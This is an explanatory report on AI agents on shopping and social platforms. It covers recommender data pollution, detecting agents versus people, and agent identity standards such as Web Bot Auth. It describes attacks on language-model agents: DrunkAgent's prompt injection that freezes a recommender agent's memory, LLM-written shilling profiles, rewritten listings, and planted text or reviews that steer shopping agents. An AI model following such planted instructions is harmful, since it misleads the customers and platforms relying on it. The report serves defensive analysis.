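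Li and colleagues conclude that popularity and the links between forums matter more on Moltbook than personal preference. They suggest this may be because many agents run on the same few models, owners needn't give them reading preferences, and agents forget most of what happened in earlier sessions. They couldn't test this explanation because they had no access to the agents' settings.

The conclusion is a little too strong, because the study supports the claim that agents have weak preferences but not that they have none. ItemKNN also uses each agent's own history, and its MRR was almost 50% higher than TopPopular's, so that history helped put the right forum near the top. The researchers did not run the same test on a human forum either.

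### How much of this applies to a shop

A user's agent usually has a task from a person, unlike a Moltbook agent, which browses a forum without a particular task. If a user's agent buys a 1.1 kg laptop for a woman who asked for a light one, the purchase still reflects what she wanted. Purchases by users' agents probably reflect human preferences much more than Moltbook posts do. Their clicks probably reflect those preferences less than purchases do, because agents make many clicks only to compare products.

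There is little direct evidence on whether agents distort what a platform recommends. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), agents acted as customers using Amazon's assistant Rufus, and an agent and a human participant chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. Two people given the same shopping task might also rarely choose the same product from such a large catalogue, so the low figure may not mean that agents choose differently from people.

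Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behind the Prompt* that an owner can privately tell an agent to do anything it might have done by itself, so nobody can tell from one action whether the agent or the owner chose it. They also used 12 days of Moltbook data to measure how lower-quality agents affect a model's training. They sorted agents by signs of quality such as a verified email address, a confirmed owner and reputation, then trained a model to predict upvotes.

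The experiment's measure, AUC, is the chance that the model scores an upvoted example above one without an upvote, so guessing gives 0.5. When agents with few signs of quality replaced half of the better ones in the training data, AUC fell from 0.640 to 0.586. The paper describes this as an 8.5% drop, but the model lost 39% of its advantage over guessing. Both groups were agents, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when agents join a human site.

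### When agents make a fifth of the purchases

Li and colleagues warn that agents on a human platform could pollute its training data. For example, suppose a shop sells eight watch models and lists them with the best seller first. It sells 1,000 watches a month, 800 to people and 200 to agents, and the agents all choose watch A. Of the 800 people, 80 take whatever is listed first. The other 720 compare the models, and 15% of them choose watch B, 10% choose A, and 12.5% choose each of the remaining six. So watch A is the least popular model among these 720 people.

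| Month | Listed first | A, bought by people | A, bought by agents | B, bought by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | B | 72 | 200 | 188 |
| Second | A | 152 | 200 | 108 |

After the first month A has 272 sales and B has 188, so the shop moves A to the top. In the second month, the 80 people who buy whichever watch is listed first buy A. If the shop removes the agents' purchases after the first month, B stays on top, but if it waits until the end of the second, the people's purchases alone favour A by 152 to 108. By then the agents have changed what people buy, so deleting the agents' records no longer undoes the damage.

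The example exaggerates how much agents agree with each other. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop and asked three models to pick one of eight products for "a typical person". Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. In the example, product A would need about 63% of the agents' purchases to come first, assuming they spread the rest evenly. Real customers also give their agents conditions, which should spread the choices further.

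All three models in the mock shop also favoured products in the top row, so a platform that learns from agents' purchases would partly be learning the effects of its own page layout. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially and the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. The platform could mistake the effects of such an update for a change in public taste.

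Li and colleagues also warn that unidentified agents can make a platform choose the wrong algorithm. Suppose a personalised method finds the right product for 30% of people and 10% of agents, while a bestseller list finds it for 25% of people and 40% of agents. If agents are a fifth of the test group, the personalised method scores 26% and the bestseller list 28%. The platform would switch to the list, which works less well for people.

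The study proposes detecting agents and leaving their data out of both training and testing, but didn't try this. The approach depends on recognising agents, which the next section covers. It would also discard useful information when an agent's purchase reflects what its user wants. A shop could keep the purchase in that customer's record but ignore the clicks that led to it, though this also appears to be untested.

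The same study tested something close to robust training, in which a system gives doubtful data less weight. Weighting each interaction by the votes it had received raised Recall@10 from 2.36% to 5.58% for ItemKNN and from 2.32% to 5.30% for TopPopular, but hardly changed it for BPR-MF. Such weighting could help a shop or forum where other users rate contributions, but somebody with many accounts could cast the votes too.

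### Fake shoppers and rewritten listings

In a shilling attack, an attacker uses fake profiles, ratings or item text to push an item up or down in recommendations. The older form uses fake customers. Suppose 20 fake accounts each buy a useless gadget together with the popular tent from the earlier example. The gadget's similarity to the tent is then 20 / √(420 × 20) = 0.22, while the mat's falls to 0.195. The gadget therefore ranks above the mat, even though 40 real people bought the mat with the tent. A platform can make this harder by ignoring similarities based on few buyers, which forces the attacker to run more accounts.

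Older fake profiles often gave the target the highest or lowest possible rating and included no written reviews. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) describes how language-model agents can rate and review items like real users, with very little knowledge of the system under attack. In its tests, these fake users substantially raised the target item's ranking. Such profiles could get past filters that look for extreme ratings or missing reviews.

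Many newer recommenders represent a product by its text instead of an ID number, so that they can recommend it before anybody has bought it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, showed that a seller can exploit this without fake customers, by changing only the product's description. In their attack, TextSimu, several language-model agents with different personas rewrite the description to resemble those of popular products, then revise it according to how often the recommender shows the item. The seller knows nothing about the recommender's internals but can query it a limited number of times.

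The researchers tested four such recommenders on Amazon data for beauty products, musical instruments and office supplies. They promoted unpopular items that had almost no chance of being recommended before the attack. Afterwards, the items appeared in the top 50 for between 0.9% and 7.4% of users. The highest figure came from Recformer, the recommender that relies most on text, on the beauty data, where the best rival attack reached 5.9%. Adding fake customers to TextSimu raised the 7.4% to about 10%. Recformer's result on office supplies was 1.25%, which is about 50 times what random recommendation would give in a catalogue of 202,514 items. Older text attacks, which change a few letters or words, had almost no effect.

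The cost of an attack that uses only fake customers depends on the size of the platform. Wang and colleagues argue that it is too expensive, because an attacker would need more than 0.1% of all accounts. In their beauty data, which contain 13,952 users, 0.1% is 14 accounts, which one person could easily create. On LinkedIn it would be 1.2 million.

The RewriteDetection defence gives a language model the first part of an item's description and has it write the rest. If the result closely matches the real text, a language model probably wrote the original. The detector also checks whether replacing the text changes how often the platform recommends the item. Of the items it flagged, 93% to 95% were malicious, and it caught 93% to 96% of all malicious items. Language models that judged the text without special training were right about two thirds of the time.

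The detector would be less reliable in a real catalogue. The paper treats 50% as random guessing, which suggests that half of the test items were malicious. If so, the detector flagged about 5% of the honest items in the beauty data. At that rate, if only one listing in 100 were malicious, about five in six flags would be false. Many honest sellers also now use language models to write their descriptions, and the test doesn't show how the detector would treat those descriptions.

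### Misleading the platform's own agents

Some experimental recommenders contain their own agents, which exist only inside the platform's ranking system. In AgentCF, a language model plays each user and each product, and gives each one a written memory that it updates as they interact. *Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on this memory called DrunkAgent.

The attacker is again a seller who controls one product's description. The description contains persuasive text and a prompt injection that stops the product's agent from updating its memory, so the seller's wording stays in that memory whatever real customers do. The researchers developed the attack on a separate model, without access to the target recommender.

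The attack was tested on three versions of AgentCF, using Amazon data for CDs, office products and musical instruments. For each user, the recommender ranked the target product against nine others. It put the target first for 1% to 5% of users before the attack and 13% to 49% after it, depending on the version and the data. With basic AgentCF on the CD data, the share rose from 5% to 40%, but it reached only 7% when the attack ran without the part that blocks memory updates. None of six older text attacks put the target first for more than 16% of users in any test.

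Each dataset had only about 100 users, so the rise from 5% to 40% represents about 35 people. The agents also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and newer ones may resist such instructions better. The attack is still a good reason not to let a seller's text directly change a recommender's memory.

The researchers tried one defence, which was to have another model paraphrase the description before the recommender read it. This didn't stop the attack, and it made the attack slightly stronger on the office products. Monitoring the recommender's overall accuracy wouldn't help much either, because the attack hardly changed it. The researchers also suggest checking memories and cleaning the input, but they didn't test either.

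### Misleading the user's agent

A user's agent reads descriptions and reviews too. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect new forms of manipulation as services compete for agents' choices instead of people's attention. Sellers can already influence those choices without hidden instructions. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, a seller's AI rewrote a product's description after studying competitors' sales. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of sales in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model the shopping agent used.

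An agent that clicks on a user's behalf can also spoil that user's recommendations. *The Like Trap* (2026) examines feeds that show more of whatever resembles the posts a user has liked. An attacker publishes a chain of posts. The agent likes the early ones, and those likes bring later, less similar posts into the feed. The researchers simulated 50 users for 400 rounds each, with an OpenClaw agent that could like a post, refresh the feed or do nothing. The attacker's posts eventually filled a large part of the feed. The agent kept no memory between rounds, which may have made it easier to manipulate.

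Reviews are another weak point, since often anyone with an account can write one. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search a shop and rank its products for the user. They collected 131,459 reviews of 2,085 products from the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao. In the four categories they examined closely, only about 20% of the review text said anything concrete about a product or its delivery. The rest was mostly general praise and similar remarks.

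The researchers took the product that an agent had ranked last and edited its reviews, adding a sentence of praise that gave no new information about the product. The more reviews they edited, the higher the agent ranked it.

Sieve, the part of ANTIDOTE that deals with this problem, first uses a language model to extract the concrete claims from the reviews, such as "the motor is quiet", and discard the general praise. It then merges claims that mean the same thing and records only whether each one occurs, so a hundred reviews that praise a quiet motor count the same as one. Positive and negative claims stay separate.

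With Sieve, empty praise in every review moved the last-placed product up only two places. Without the merging step, it rose 13 places with GPT-5.5 as the ranking model and 17 with Qwen3.5. When the attacker knew how Sieve worked, the product rose five and seven places.

Invented claims are harder to stop because Sieve doesn't check whether a claim is true. The table shows how many places the last product in a list gained with GPT-5.5. The lists averaged 52 products. SafeGEO is a rival defence.

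| Reviews with invented claims | No defence | SafeGEO | Sieve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 28 | 21 | 13 |
| 100% | 40 | 30 | 14 |

Sieve leaves attackers little to gain from repeating a lie, but the first lies still do nearly all their damage. It therefore helps much more against an attacker with hundreds of fake accounts than against one with a few. Merging repeated claims also discards information that an honest shopper would want. One complaint about an overheating battery counts as much as 300, so a competitor might need only one false review to harm a good product. The researchers tested attempts to promote a product but not attempts to demote one.

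ANTIDOTE's other part, Forage, makes the agent search again for features that are rare in the first results, so it sees a wider range of products. Together, the two parts raised the share of suitable products in the top ten by a relative 3% to 6%, for example from 56.0% to 58.2% on Taobao. The customers were invented, and another language model judged which products suited them.

In the Taobao test with GPT-5.5, the agent sent five searches instead of one, read and wrote about 197,000 tokens instead of 87,000, and took 34 seconds instead of 20. If many agents adopted Forage, shops would answer up to five times as many searches from them. Sieve needs no extra searches. A shop could prepare Sieve's summaries of claims once for every agent, but the agents would then have to trust the shop's account of what its customers wrote.

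## Can a platform tell a person, a helpful agent and a malicious one apart?

Whether software is operating a browser and whether the visitor is doing harm are separate questions, though bot detection has mostly treated them as one. A thief can type a stolen password by hand, and a customer can send an agent to check an order. A shop only has to answer the first question to keep agents' clicks out of its training data, but it has to answer the second to stop password thieves.

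### Names and addresses

The name a client gives is the easiest evidence to check, but impostors can use an agent's name, and an agent that operates Chrome usually sends Chrome's name. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a site with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, and sent seven agents to it. Six completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Meta's Manus, which is listed in its public directory of bots, so it probably recognised Manus because Manus identifies itself. Blocking by name therefore mainly affects agents that give their real names. The test didn't cover Cloudflare's paid services, which may do better.

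Network addresses have become less useful for telling people from agents, because an agentic browser on the user's own computer has the household's address, and some cloud agents also connect through home internet lines. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,383 visits to test sites by six agents, six older tools and themselves, then trained a classifier to name the source of a visit. Using only the address and its network, the classifier was right 60% of the time. It did better on cloud agents than on those running on the researchers' own machines.

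A browser also leaves traces in the TLS handshake, the step that sets up an encrypted connection. It sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, and this list differs between programs. The list can expose a simple script that claims to be Chrome, but an agent that operates the real Chrome sends Chrome's own list. Using the handshake alone, the classifier was right 45% of the time. The classifier in *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) never correctly identified Google's Gemini agent from its handshake, because the connections of Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT were almost identical.

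### What the browser reveals

Once a page has loaded, its scripts can read the browser's screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and many other details, which together make up a browser fingerprint. The fingerprint is much better evidence of where a visit comes from. Fayolle and colleagues identified the source correctly in 93% of visits from the fingerprint alone, and in 99% when they added the address and the handshake.

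Cloud agents are the easiest to recognise this way, because each provider tends to run its agents on similar virtual machines. In both this study and *FP-Agent*, ChatGPT's cloud agent consistently reported 13 processor cores and the same unusual screen size.

The evidence is weaker for an agent on the user's own computer, since the fingerprint mostly describes the computer. OpenAI's Atlas, Claude's browser extension and the open-source agent Browser Use all produced the same fingerprint on the same Mac. Partly for this reason, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria reached an F1 of only 0.82 with fingerprints. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses members of a group or wrongly adds others to it. No agent in their data shared a fingerprint with a person, but the people used their own computers, and the researchers warn that such overlaps may well occur in practice.

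### Timing and movement

The seven agents in *FP-Agent* jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while people move a mouse along a path. Some agents pasted text or filled a whole field at once, and others typed with gaps of a few milliseconds between keystrokes. The 56 students who did the same tasks typed more slowly and much less evenly. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.999 using behaviour alone.

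Such a classifier detects the automation software that carries out the model's commands rather than the model's reasoning. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) expected agents to pause while the model computed its next step and then act in a burst. They designed four measures to capture this rhythm, but their detector still found every agent without them. The useful evidence was that the automation software doesn't produce the continuous signals of a physical mouse or scroll wheel. This evidence shows how a click reached the page, so it will stop being useful if agents start to operate browsers differently.

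Visit length is no longer a good way to tell people from agents. On the test shop in *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), the median visit lasted 4 seconds for scripted bots, 39 for people and 44 for agents. The gaps between requests differed more, with a median of 3.2 seconds for agents and 0.6 for people, probably because a model needs time to choose its next step. But when Kang and colleagues used only request timing, their classifier was worse at recognising people than at recognising any of the agents, with an F1 of 0.54 for people.

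Behaviour also takes time to observe. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' combined evidence reached an F1 of just over 0.6. The *FP-Agent* classifier needed about a minute to approach its best result, or three minutes with behaviour alone. An agent checking a single price may have left by then. Pogorelec (2026), in *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test*, adds that requests to APIs and mobile services may never run a page's scripts, in which case the site records no movement.

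### Why a CAPTCHA no longer settles the question

CAPTCHAs use tasks meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Models that can read images and operate buttons have removed much of that difference. Fayolle and colleagues protected their test sites with two CAPTCHA products and several other checks, separately and in combination, and some agents got through all of them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on shops' readiness for agents, also cites research in which such challenges did not reliably stop agents.

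CAPTCHAs still filter out many basic bots. Simple download programs failed both products, and scripted browsers passed only one. But a correct answer is no longer good evidence that a person is present. Many newer CAPTCHAs don't show a puzzle. They score the visitor's browser and movements in the background, so they rely on the same evidence as the detectors above and have the same weaknesses.

A CAPTCHA is also the wrong test for a user's agent. If somebody has told an agent to reorder printer paper, a real customer is behind the visit whether or not the agent can solve a puzzle.

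### How far to trust the academic detectors

The best results in all five studies are close to perfect:

| Study | Automated visits | People for comparison | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria | 7 agents, 1,000 runs each | 56 students, 546 sessions | F1 of 1.00 |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents and 6 older tools | The researchers, on two laptops | 99% correct |
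| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents and 3 crawlers, 30 runs each | 30 people | 100% correct |
| Choudhary and colleagues | 1,025 sessions by one agent, 5,000 synthetic bot samples | Over 14,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs | Every agent found, 0.7% to 1.5% of people misjudged |
| *Proof-of-Agentness* | 216 agent visits, 432 bot visits | 12 people, 72 visits | All 24 human test visits correct |

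These studies give good evidence that current agents differ from people, but much weaker evidence about false alarms, because most of them tested few people. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of people would still judge 30 people without a mistake about 55% of the time (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). Kang and colleagues' perfect score therefore can't rule out a false-alarm rate that would be a serious problem for a large shop. Their participants also used a laptop belonging to the researchers, to protect the participants' privacy, so the network evidence may partly reflect the laptop.

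The *FP-Agent* classifier did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Kang and colleagues trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 from behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser fingerprints raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. A shop whose pages differ from the training site should expect results closer to these. New versions of the agents could cause a similar drop, but they acknowledge that they didn't test this.

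The choice of categories also affects whether a detector can recognise agents. Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors to classify visitors as humans or bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome. Three detectors each classified 30% to 39% of these sessions as human. The fourth classified them all as bots, so a shop using it could not admit agents while blocking bots. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the detectors recognised every agent.

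Bots and agents can still be hard to tell apart. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, two of the four models misclassified 46 and 47 of the 360 bot visits as agents. A shop that used either model and admitted every visitor classified as an agent would have let in about one bot in eight.

All five studies score how well a method recognises automation. None has a category for malicious agents, so a fraudster's agent labelled "agent" counts as a correct answer.

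### From automated to harmful

The agent that posed as a desktop browser at the telecom carrier shows how a company can answer the two questions separately. When a new browser version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but about 98% of the agent's traffic switched within 48 hours. Pogorelec explains that such a jump happens when one operator updates a whole fleet of cloud browsers. No single visit would have revealed this, because a newly updated browser is not unusual. The same method would miss an agent on users' own computers, where browsers update at different times.

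The carrier then had to decide whether the traffic was harmful. The agent had completed the extra security step at sign-in, and all its actions were things a customer might delegate. The carrier's detection system scored more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring. That seems sensible, because blocking all automated traffic would probably have stopped thousands of its own customers' tasks.

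In another of Cequence's cases, behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a global consumer brand over 31 days. About 82% of them, or 2.9 million, had bot scores too low for conventional detection to react. Cequence sells this kind of analysis, and its account doesn't include how many genuine customers were blocked.

Cequence recommends judging a visitor by the whole session. A client that only opens the sign-in page and fails to sign in every time is abusing the site, whatever name it gives. Most cases are less clear. Pogorelec notes that an authorised assistant checking an order can at first look like a bot trying to get into an account, so a site has to consider the sequence, speed and number of its actions. Judging the whole session may still miss a dishonest user who spreads the work over many accounts and does only a little with each.

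DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026) reports that AI bots sent 99.7 million requests to its customers' login pages in June 2026, up from 11.9 million in January. DataDome thinks some came from legitimate agents but notes that the same pattern can resemble the testing of stolen passwords. Agentic browsers probably sent a minority of these requests, since DataDome counted 12.5 million requests from these browsers across all pages in August.

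### What most websites stop

Many websites stop very little automated traffic of any kind. In June 2026 DataDome sent ten types of test bot to the homepages of 21,491 heavily visited sites. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that 65.3% of the sites neither blocked nor challenged any of the ten, and only 2.4% stopped them all. DataDome's report also found that 5.5% stopped every basic bot and 3.1% stopped every bot that used a real browser.

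The share of sites with full protection fell from 8.4% in 2024 to 2.8% in 2025. The 2026 test added fake AI agents and advanced bots, which made a perfect score harder to reach, so the drop doesn't show that sites have become more careless.

The test is also weak evidence of how well sites protect their most important pages. A shop may let any visitor read its homepage but still guard its login and checkout. And because DataDome counted only the bots that got through, a site that blocked every visitor, including people, would have had a perfect score.

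### Most alarms can be false even when the detector is good

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 sessions, 1% of them malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

```
malicious:   10,000 × 95%  =   9,500 flagged
harmless:   990,000 ×  2%  =  19,800 flagged
total:                        29,300 flagged, of which 32% are malicious
```

Two out of three alarms are false, because there are 99 times as many harmless sessions as malicious ones. The same detector gives very different results on sites with more or fewer attackers:

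| Share of sessions that are malicious | Flagged per million | Of these, malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15.4% | 163,406 | 90% |
| 1% | 29,300 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 20,093 | 0.5% |

The first row uses the share of requests that DataDome attributes to bad bots at its customers' sites, according to Rijo. Most sites probably have a lower share. The last row is a guess at what happens when a platform looks only for malicious agents. If one visitor in 500 is an agent, as Packer found, and one agent in 20 is malicious, a million visitors include only 100 malicious agents. The detector finds 95 of them and raises almost 20,000 false alarms.

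These errors harm different people. In the 1% example the detector misses 500 malicious sessions, and if they are logins with stolen passwords, the account owners suffer first. False alarms affect customers and people who sent an honest agent. A customer who can't get past a check may leave, so the platform is likely to notice missed fraud more readily than lost sales. Wrong labels can also matter where nobody suspects harm. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, one large network now by default blocks bots it classifies as agents on pages of new domains that display ads.

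People who use assistive technology are especially at risk of being mistaken for agents. Somebody who browses with a keyboard and a screen reader leaves no mouse trail, and dictation software can enter text in blocks. Some agents also read a page the way a screen reader does. Kang and colleagues explain that these agents use the accessibility tree, an outline of a page's labelled buttons, links and fields. None of the five studies appears to have measured how often its detector misjudges people who use assistive technology. The human data in Choudhary and colleagues almost certainly excluded people who can't use a mouse, because every session recorded somebody solving a CAPTCHA with one.

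An average false-alarm rate can hide this problem. Suppose 1% of the harmless sessions come from people who use assistive technology, and the detector flags half of those but only 1.5% of the rest. The average is still 2%, but about 5,000 of the 19,800 false alarms affect this small group.

A platform might add a second check to reduce false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would cut false alarms from 19,800 to about 400 but raise the number of missed attacks from 500 to 975. But if the second check also looks for mouse movement, people who use assistive technology will fail it for the same reason they failed the first. Nearly all of their 5,000 false alarms would remain, while everybody else's would fall from about 15,000 to just over 200. The average false-alarm rate would drop from 2% to about 0.5%, but almost everyone still wrongly flagged would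 be a person who uses assistive technology.

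## How can an agent prove whom it acts for?

Detectors infer what a visitor is from the traces it leaves, and they sometimes misclassify people who did nothing unusual. An honest agent could remove much of this uncertainty by proving what it is. At a shop's checkout, it may need to prove which company runs it, which customer sent it and what that customer allowed. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a genuine ChatGPT agent may be working for a thief, and a customer's own agent may be ordering something she never wanted.

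### Which company runs the agent

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard by which automated clients sign their web requests so that a site can check who runs them. It relies on a pair of keys. The operator keeps a private key, which makes signatures, and publishes a matching public key, which anybody can use to check them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version, which works like this:

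1. The operator publishes its public keys in a file at a fixed location on its own web domain.
2. For each request, the agent signs certain parts with the private key. It has to include the address of the site it is visiting, the address of its own key file, and the times at which the signature starts and expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.
3. The agent sends the signature with the request, along with a list of what it covers and the address of the key file.
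4. The site fetches the key file, unless it already has a recent copy, and checks the signature.
5. The site treats the request as verified, invalid or unverified, and applies its own policy. "Unverified" covers cases such as a key file that the site couldn't reach.

Castle, a company that sells bot detection, recorded a signed request from OpenAI's agent in August 2025. In simplified form, it looked like this:

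```
request:       submit data to the page /info_device
signer:        ChatGPT's web domain
signed parts:  site, method, page, signer
starts:        1 August 2025, 13:01:38 UTC
expires:       1 August 2025, 14:01:38 UTC
```

Now suppose the password thieves who visited a marketplace under an agent's name in October want to use ChatGPT's name on a site that checks signatures:

| What the thieves' bot sends | What the site finds |
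| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's name and no signature | Nothing that links the request to OpenAI |
| ChatGPT's name, signed with the thieves' own key | The signature doesn't match OpenAI's public key |
| A valid signature under the thieves' own domain | A valid request from an unknown operator |
| The signature above, copied to the sign-in page | The page differs from the one OpenAI signed |
| The signature above, sent again to the same page within the hour | A valid signature, unless the site rejects repeats |

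The last row shows a weakness. The standard doesn't require a signature to cover the data in a request, so somebody who obtained a signed request could resend it with different data until the signature expired. It also doesn't require the signature to cover the page requested, and a copied signature that doesn't cover the page would work anywhere on the site. OpenAI's signature covered the page and included a number meant for single use, which lets a site recognise a repeat. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, worried that the signature alone might not be enough and proposed tying it to the encrypted connection, so that a copy would fail on any other connection.

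Checking signatures also creates a small risk for third parties, because the agent chooses the address from which the site fetches the keys. An attacker could use this to make many sites send requests to a victim, much as Benjamin Flesch showed with ChatGPT's page fetcher. Meunier and Major advise sites to limit the size and duration of these fetches, and forbid sites from following redirects automatically.

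### How far the standard has got

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group that October. Participants at the group's meeting the next month were sceptical, and three engineers asked for a clear definition of the problem first (IETF, 2025). One of them, Brian Campbell, suggested that the client could prove its identity more efficiently while opening the encrypted connection. In Meunier and Major's design, the client signs the request itself because the signature can then pass through the proxies between many visitors and sites.

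Another engineer, Jonathan Hoyland, warned at the meeting that anyone can host someone else's public key on their own site. In the current draft, each signature must cover the address of its key file, so nobody can move the signature to a different address. Sites must also look up the address and the key together. Otherwise, a site might store a key from an attacker's domain and later accept it as proof that a request came from OpenAI.

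The working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the document history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The draft can still change, but large companies already use it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests and that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and the hosting company Vercel check the signatures automatically. The security vendor CHEQ also lists Shopify and Amazon as adopters.

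Google and Meta have adopted signing less fully. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that the company signs only some of Google-Agent's requests and advises sites to keep checking network addresses. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October without announcing it. Jérôme Segura of DataDome, who noticed the change, still saw relatively few signed requests at the end of the month.

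These details give a rough estimate of how much agent traffic is signed. ChatGPT's cloud browser sent about 47% of the agentic-browser requests that DataDome counted in September, so if OpenAI signed them all, nearly half of the total was signed. In October, Muse sent more than half of the agent requests that HUMAN saw, so most were probably unsigned.

Google-Agent signs only some of its requests, which weakens the protection against copied names. A shop that refused every unsigned request in Google-Agent's name would turn away genuine customers. As long as it accepts some of them based on their addresses, the signature only adds to the older checks. Google also suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer first, check the signature afterwards and penalise the sender's later requests. This is sensible for product pages, but the check would come too late for orders.

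### Which customer sent it, and what she allowed

Web Bot Auth deliberately doesn't identify the customer an agent acts for. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent uses another company's remote browser. The agent and the browser both sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. The site can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it, or what Alice asked for.

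A shop needs to tell customers apart even when they use the same agent. If one person abuses a sale through ChatGPT, the shop sees only OpenAI's signature, which also appears on other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) presents this as a general problem with intermediaries, which hide the user from the site. A Hashed User ID is a partial answer. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes it as a way to act against one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code that a program calculates from other data and is hard to reverse, so the site can recognise an account without learning a name. Cloudflare has announced a coalition to take its work on agent identity to standards bodies, but hasn't named the members.

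A Hashed User ID doesn't show what the customer agreed to. Sites can record that with a delegated access token, for which OAuth 2.0 is the established standard. The customer signs in on the shop's own page, sees what the agent is asking for and approves it. The shop then gives the agent a token to send with later requests, and the agent never learns the password. Four kinds of limit can apply to the token:

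- **Scope** restricts the agent to certain actions, such as reading past orders but not changing the delivery address.
- **A spending limit** caps each order or the total.
- **Expiry** ends the permission at a set time.
- **Revocation** lets the customer cancel it earlier, without changing her password.

Scopes are usually broad labels, such as "place orders". A permission to buy one laptop for under 1,000 dollars needs extra fields that both the shop and the agent understand, and agents have no settled format for these yet. The July agenda of the IETF's OAuth group (IETF, 2026) still included presentations on use cases and gaps in agent authorisation. W3C minutes from April 2026 describe another proposal, MCPI, which combines an agent's identity with a record of who delegated what to it. Small sites may lack the resources for any of this, because they would have to run a server that issues,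 tracks and cancels tokens.

Card networks are adding similar evidence to payments. Akamai lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay among schemes that aim to prove who is behind an agent and why it is acting. In Visa's scheme, an approved agent signs its requests to the shop and can attach information that helps the shop recognise the customer. Mastercard gives the agent a substitute for the card number, tied to that agent and to the customer's limits. A network can then refuse a payment even if the shop's checks were poor. These schemes do much less about searches, reviews or clicks, because those don't involve card payments.

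### One laptop, several checks

In the earlier example, a woman wants a light laptop and her agent has found one for 940 dollars. She has allowed it to buy one laptop before midnight on Friday, for up to 1,000 dollars and for delivery to her home. On Thursday the agent sends the order with its operator's signature and her token.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, proposes three checks for any request with serious consequences. A shop, for example, first verifies the signature of the agent's operator. It then confirms that the user's permission covers this exact order and that the user hasn't withdrawn it. Finally, it applies its own limits, such as asking the user again before anything unusual or irreversible. If the order passes, the shop sends the user a receipt so that they can challenge what the agent did. The card network may run its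 own check when the shop requests payment.

| What happens instead | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A bot copies the agent's name | The signature check fails |
| The agent orders two laptops for 1,880 dollars | The order exceeds her permission |
| The agent orders on Saturday | The permission has expired |
| The agent gives a new delivery address | The shop refuses the order or asks her |
| Planted text persuades the agent to buy a bad laptop for 940 dollars | Every check passes |

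In the last case, the permission limits her loss to 1,000 dollars, but none of the checks covers whether the agent chose well. The receipt is her best protection if she reads it and the shop accepts returns.

The example combines parts that aren't always available together. At launch, OpenAI's cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites or complete payments, so it could have found the laptop and proved who ran the browser, but it couldn't have bought the laptop.

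### Rules that a site publishes for agents

A site may not allow everything a customer has permitted an agent to do. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sites publish their rules in a file called agent-permissions.json. It works like robots.txt, but covers what an agent may do on a page instead of which pages it may visit.

Resource rules apply to particular buttons, links and forms. Each rule permits or forbids an action by agents, and can add a rate limit or require the user's confirmation. For example, a rule can allow an agent to click "Post" at most ten times an hour. Action guidelines are written instructions about behaviour that can't be tied to a single button, such as a ban on sending users direct messages. The file can also direct agents to an API. A travel site could use the file to let agents check seats freely but require a person's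 approval before they pay.

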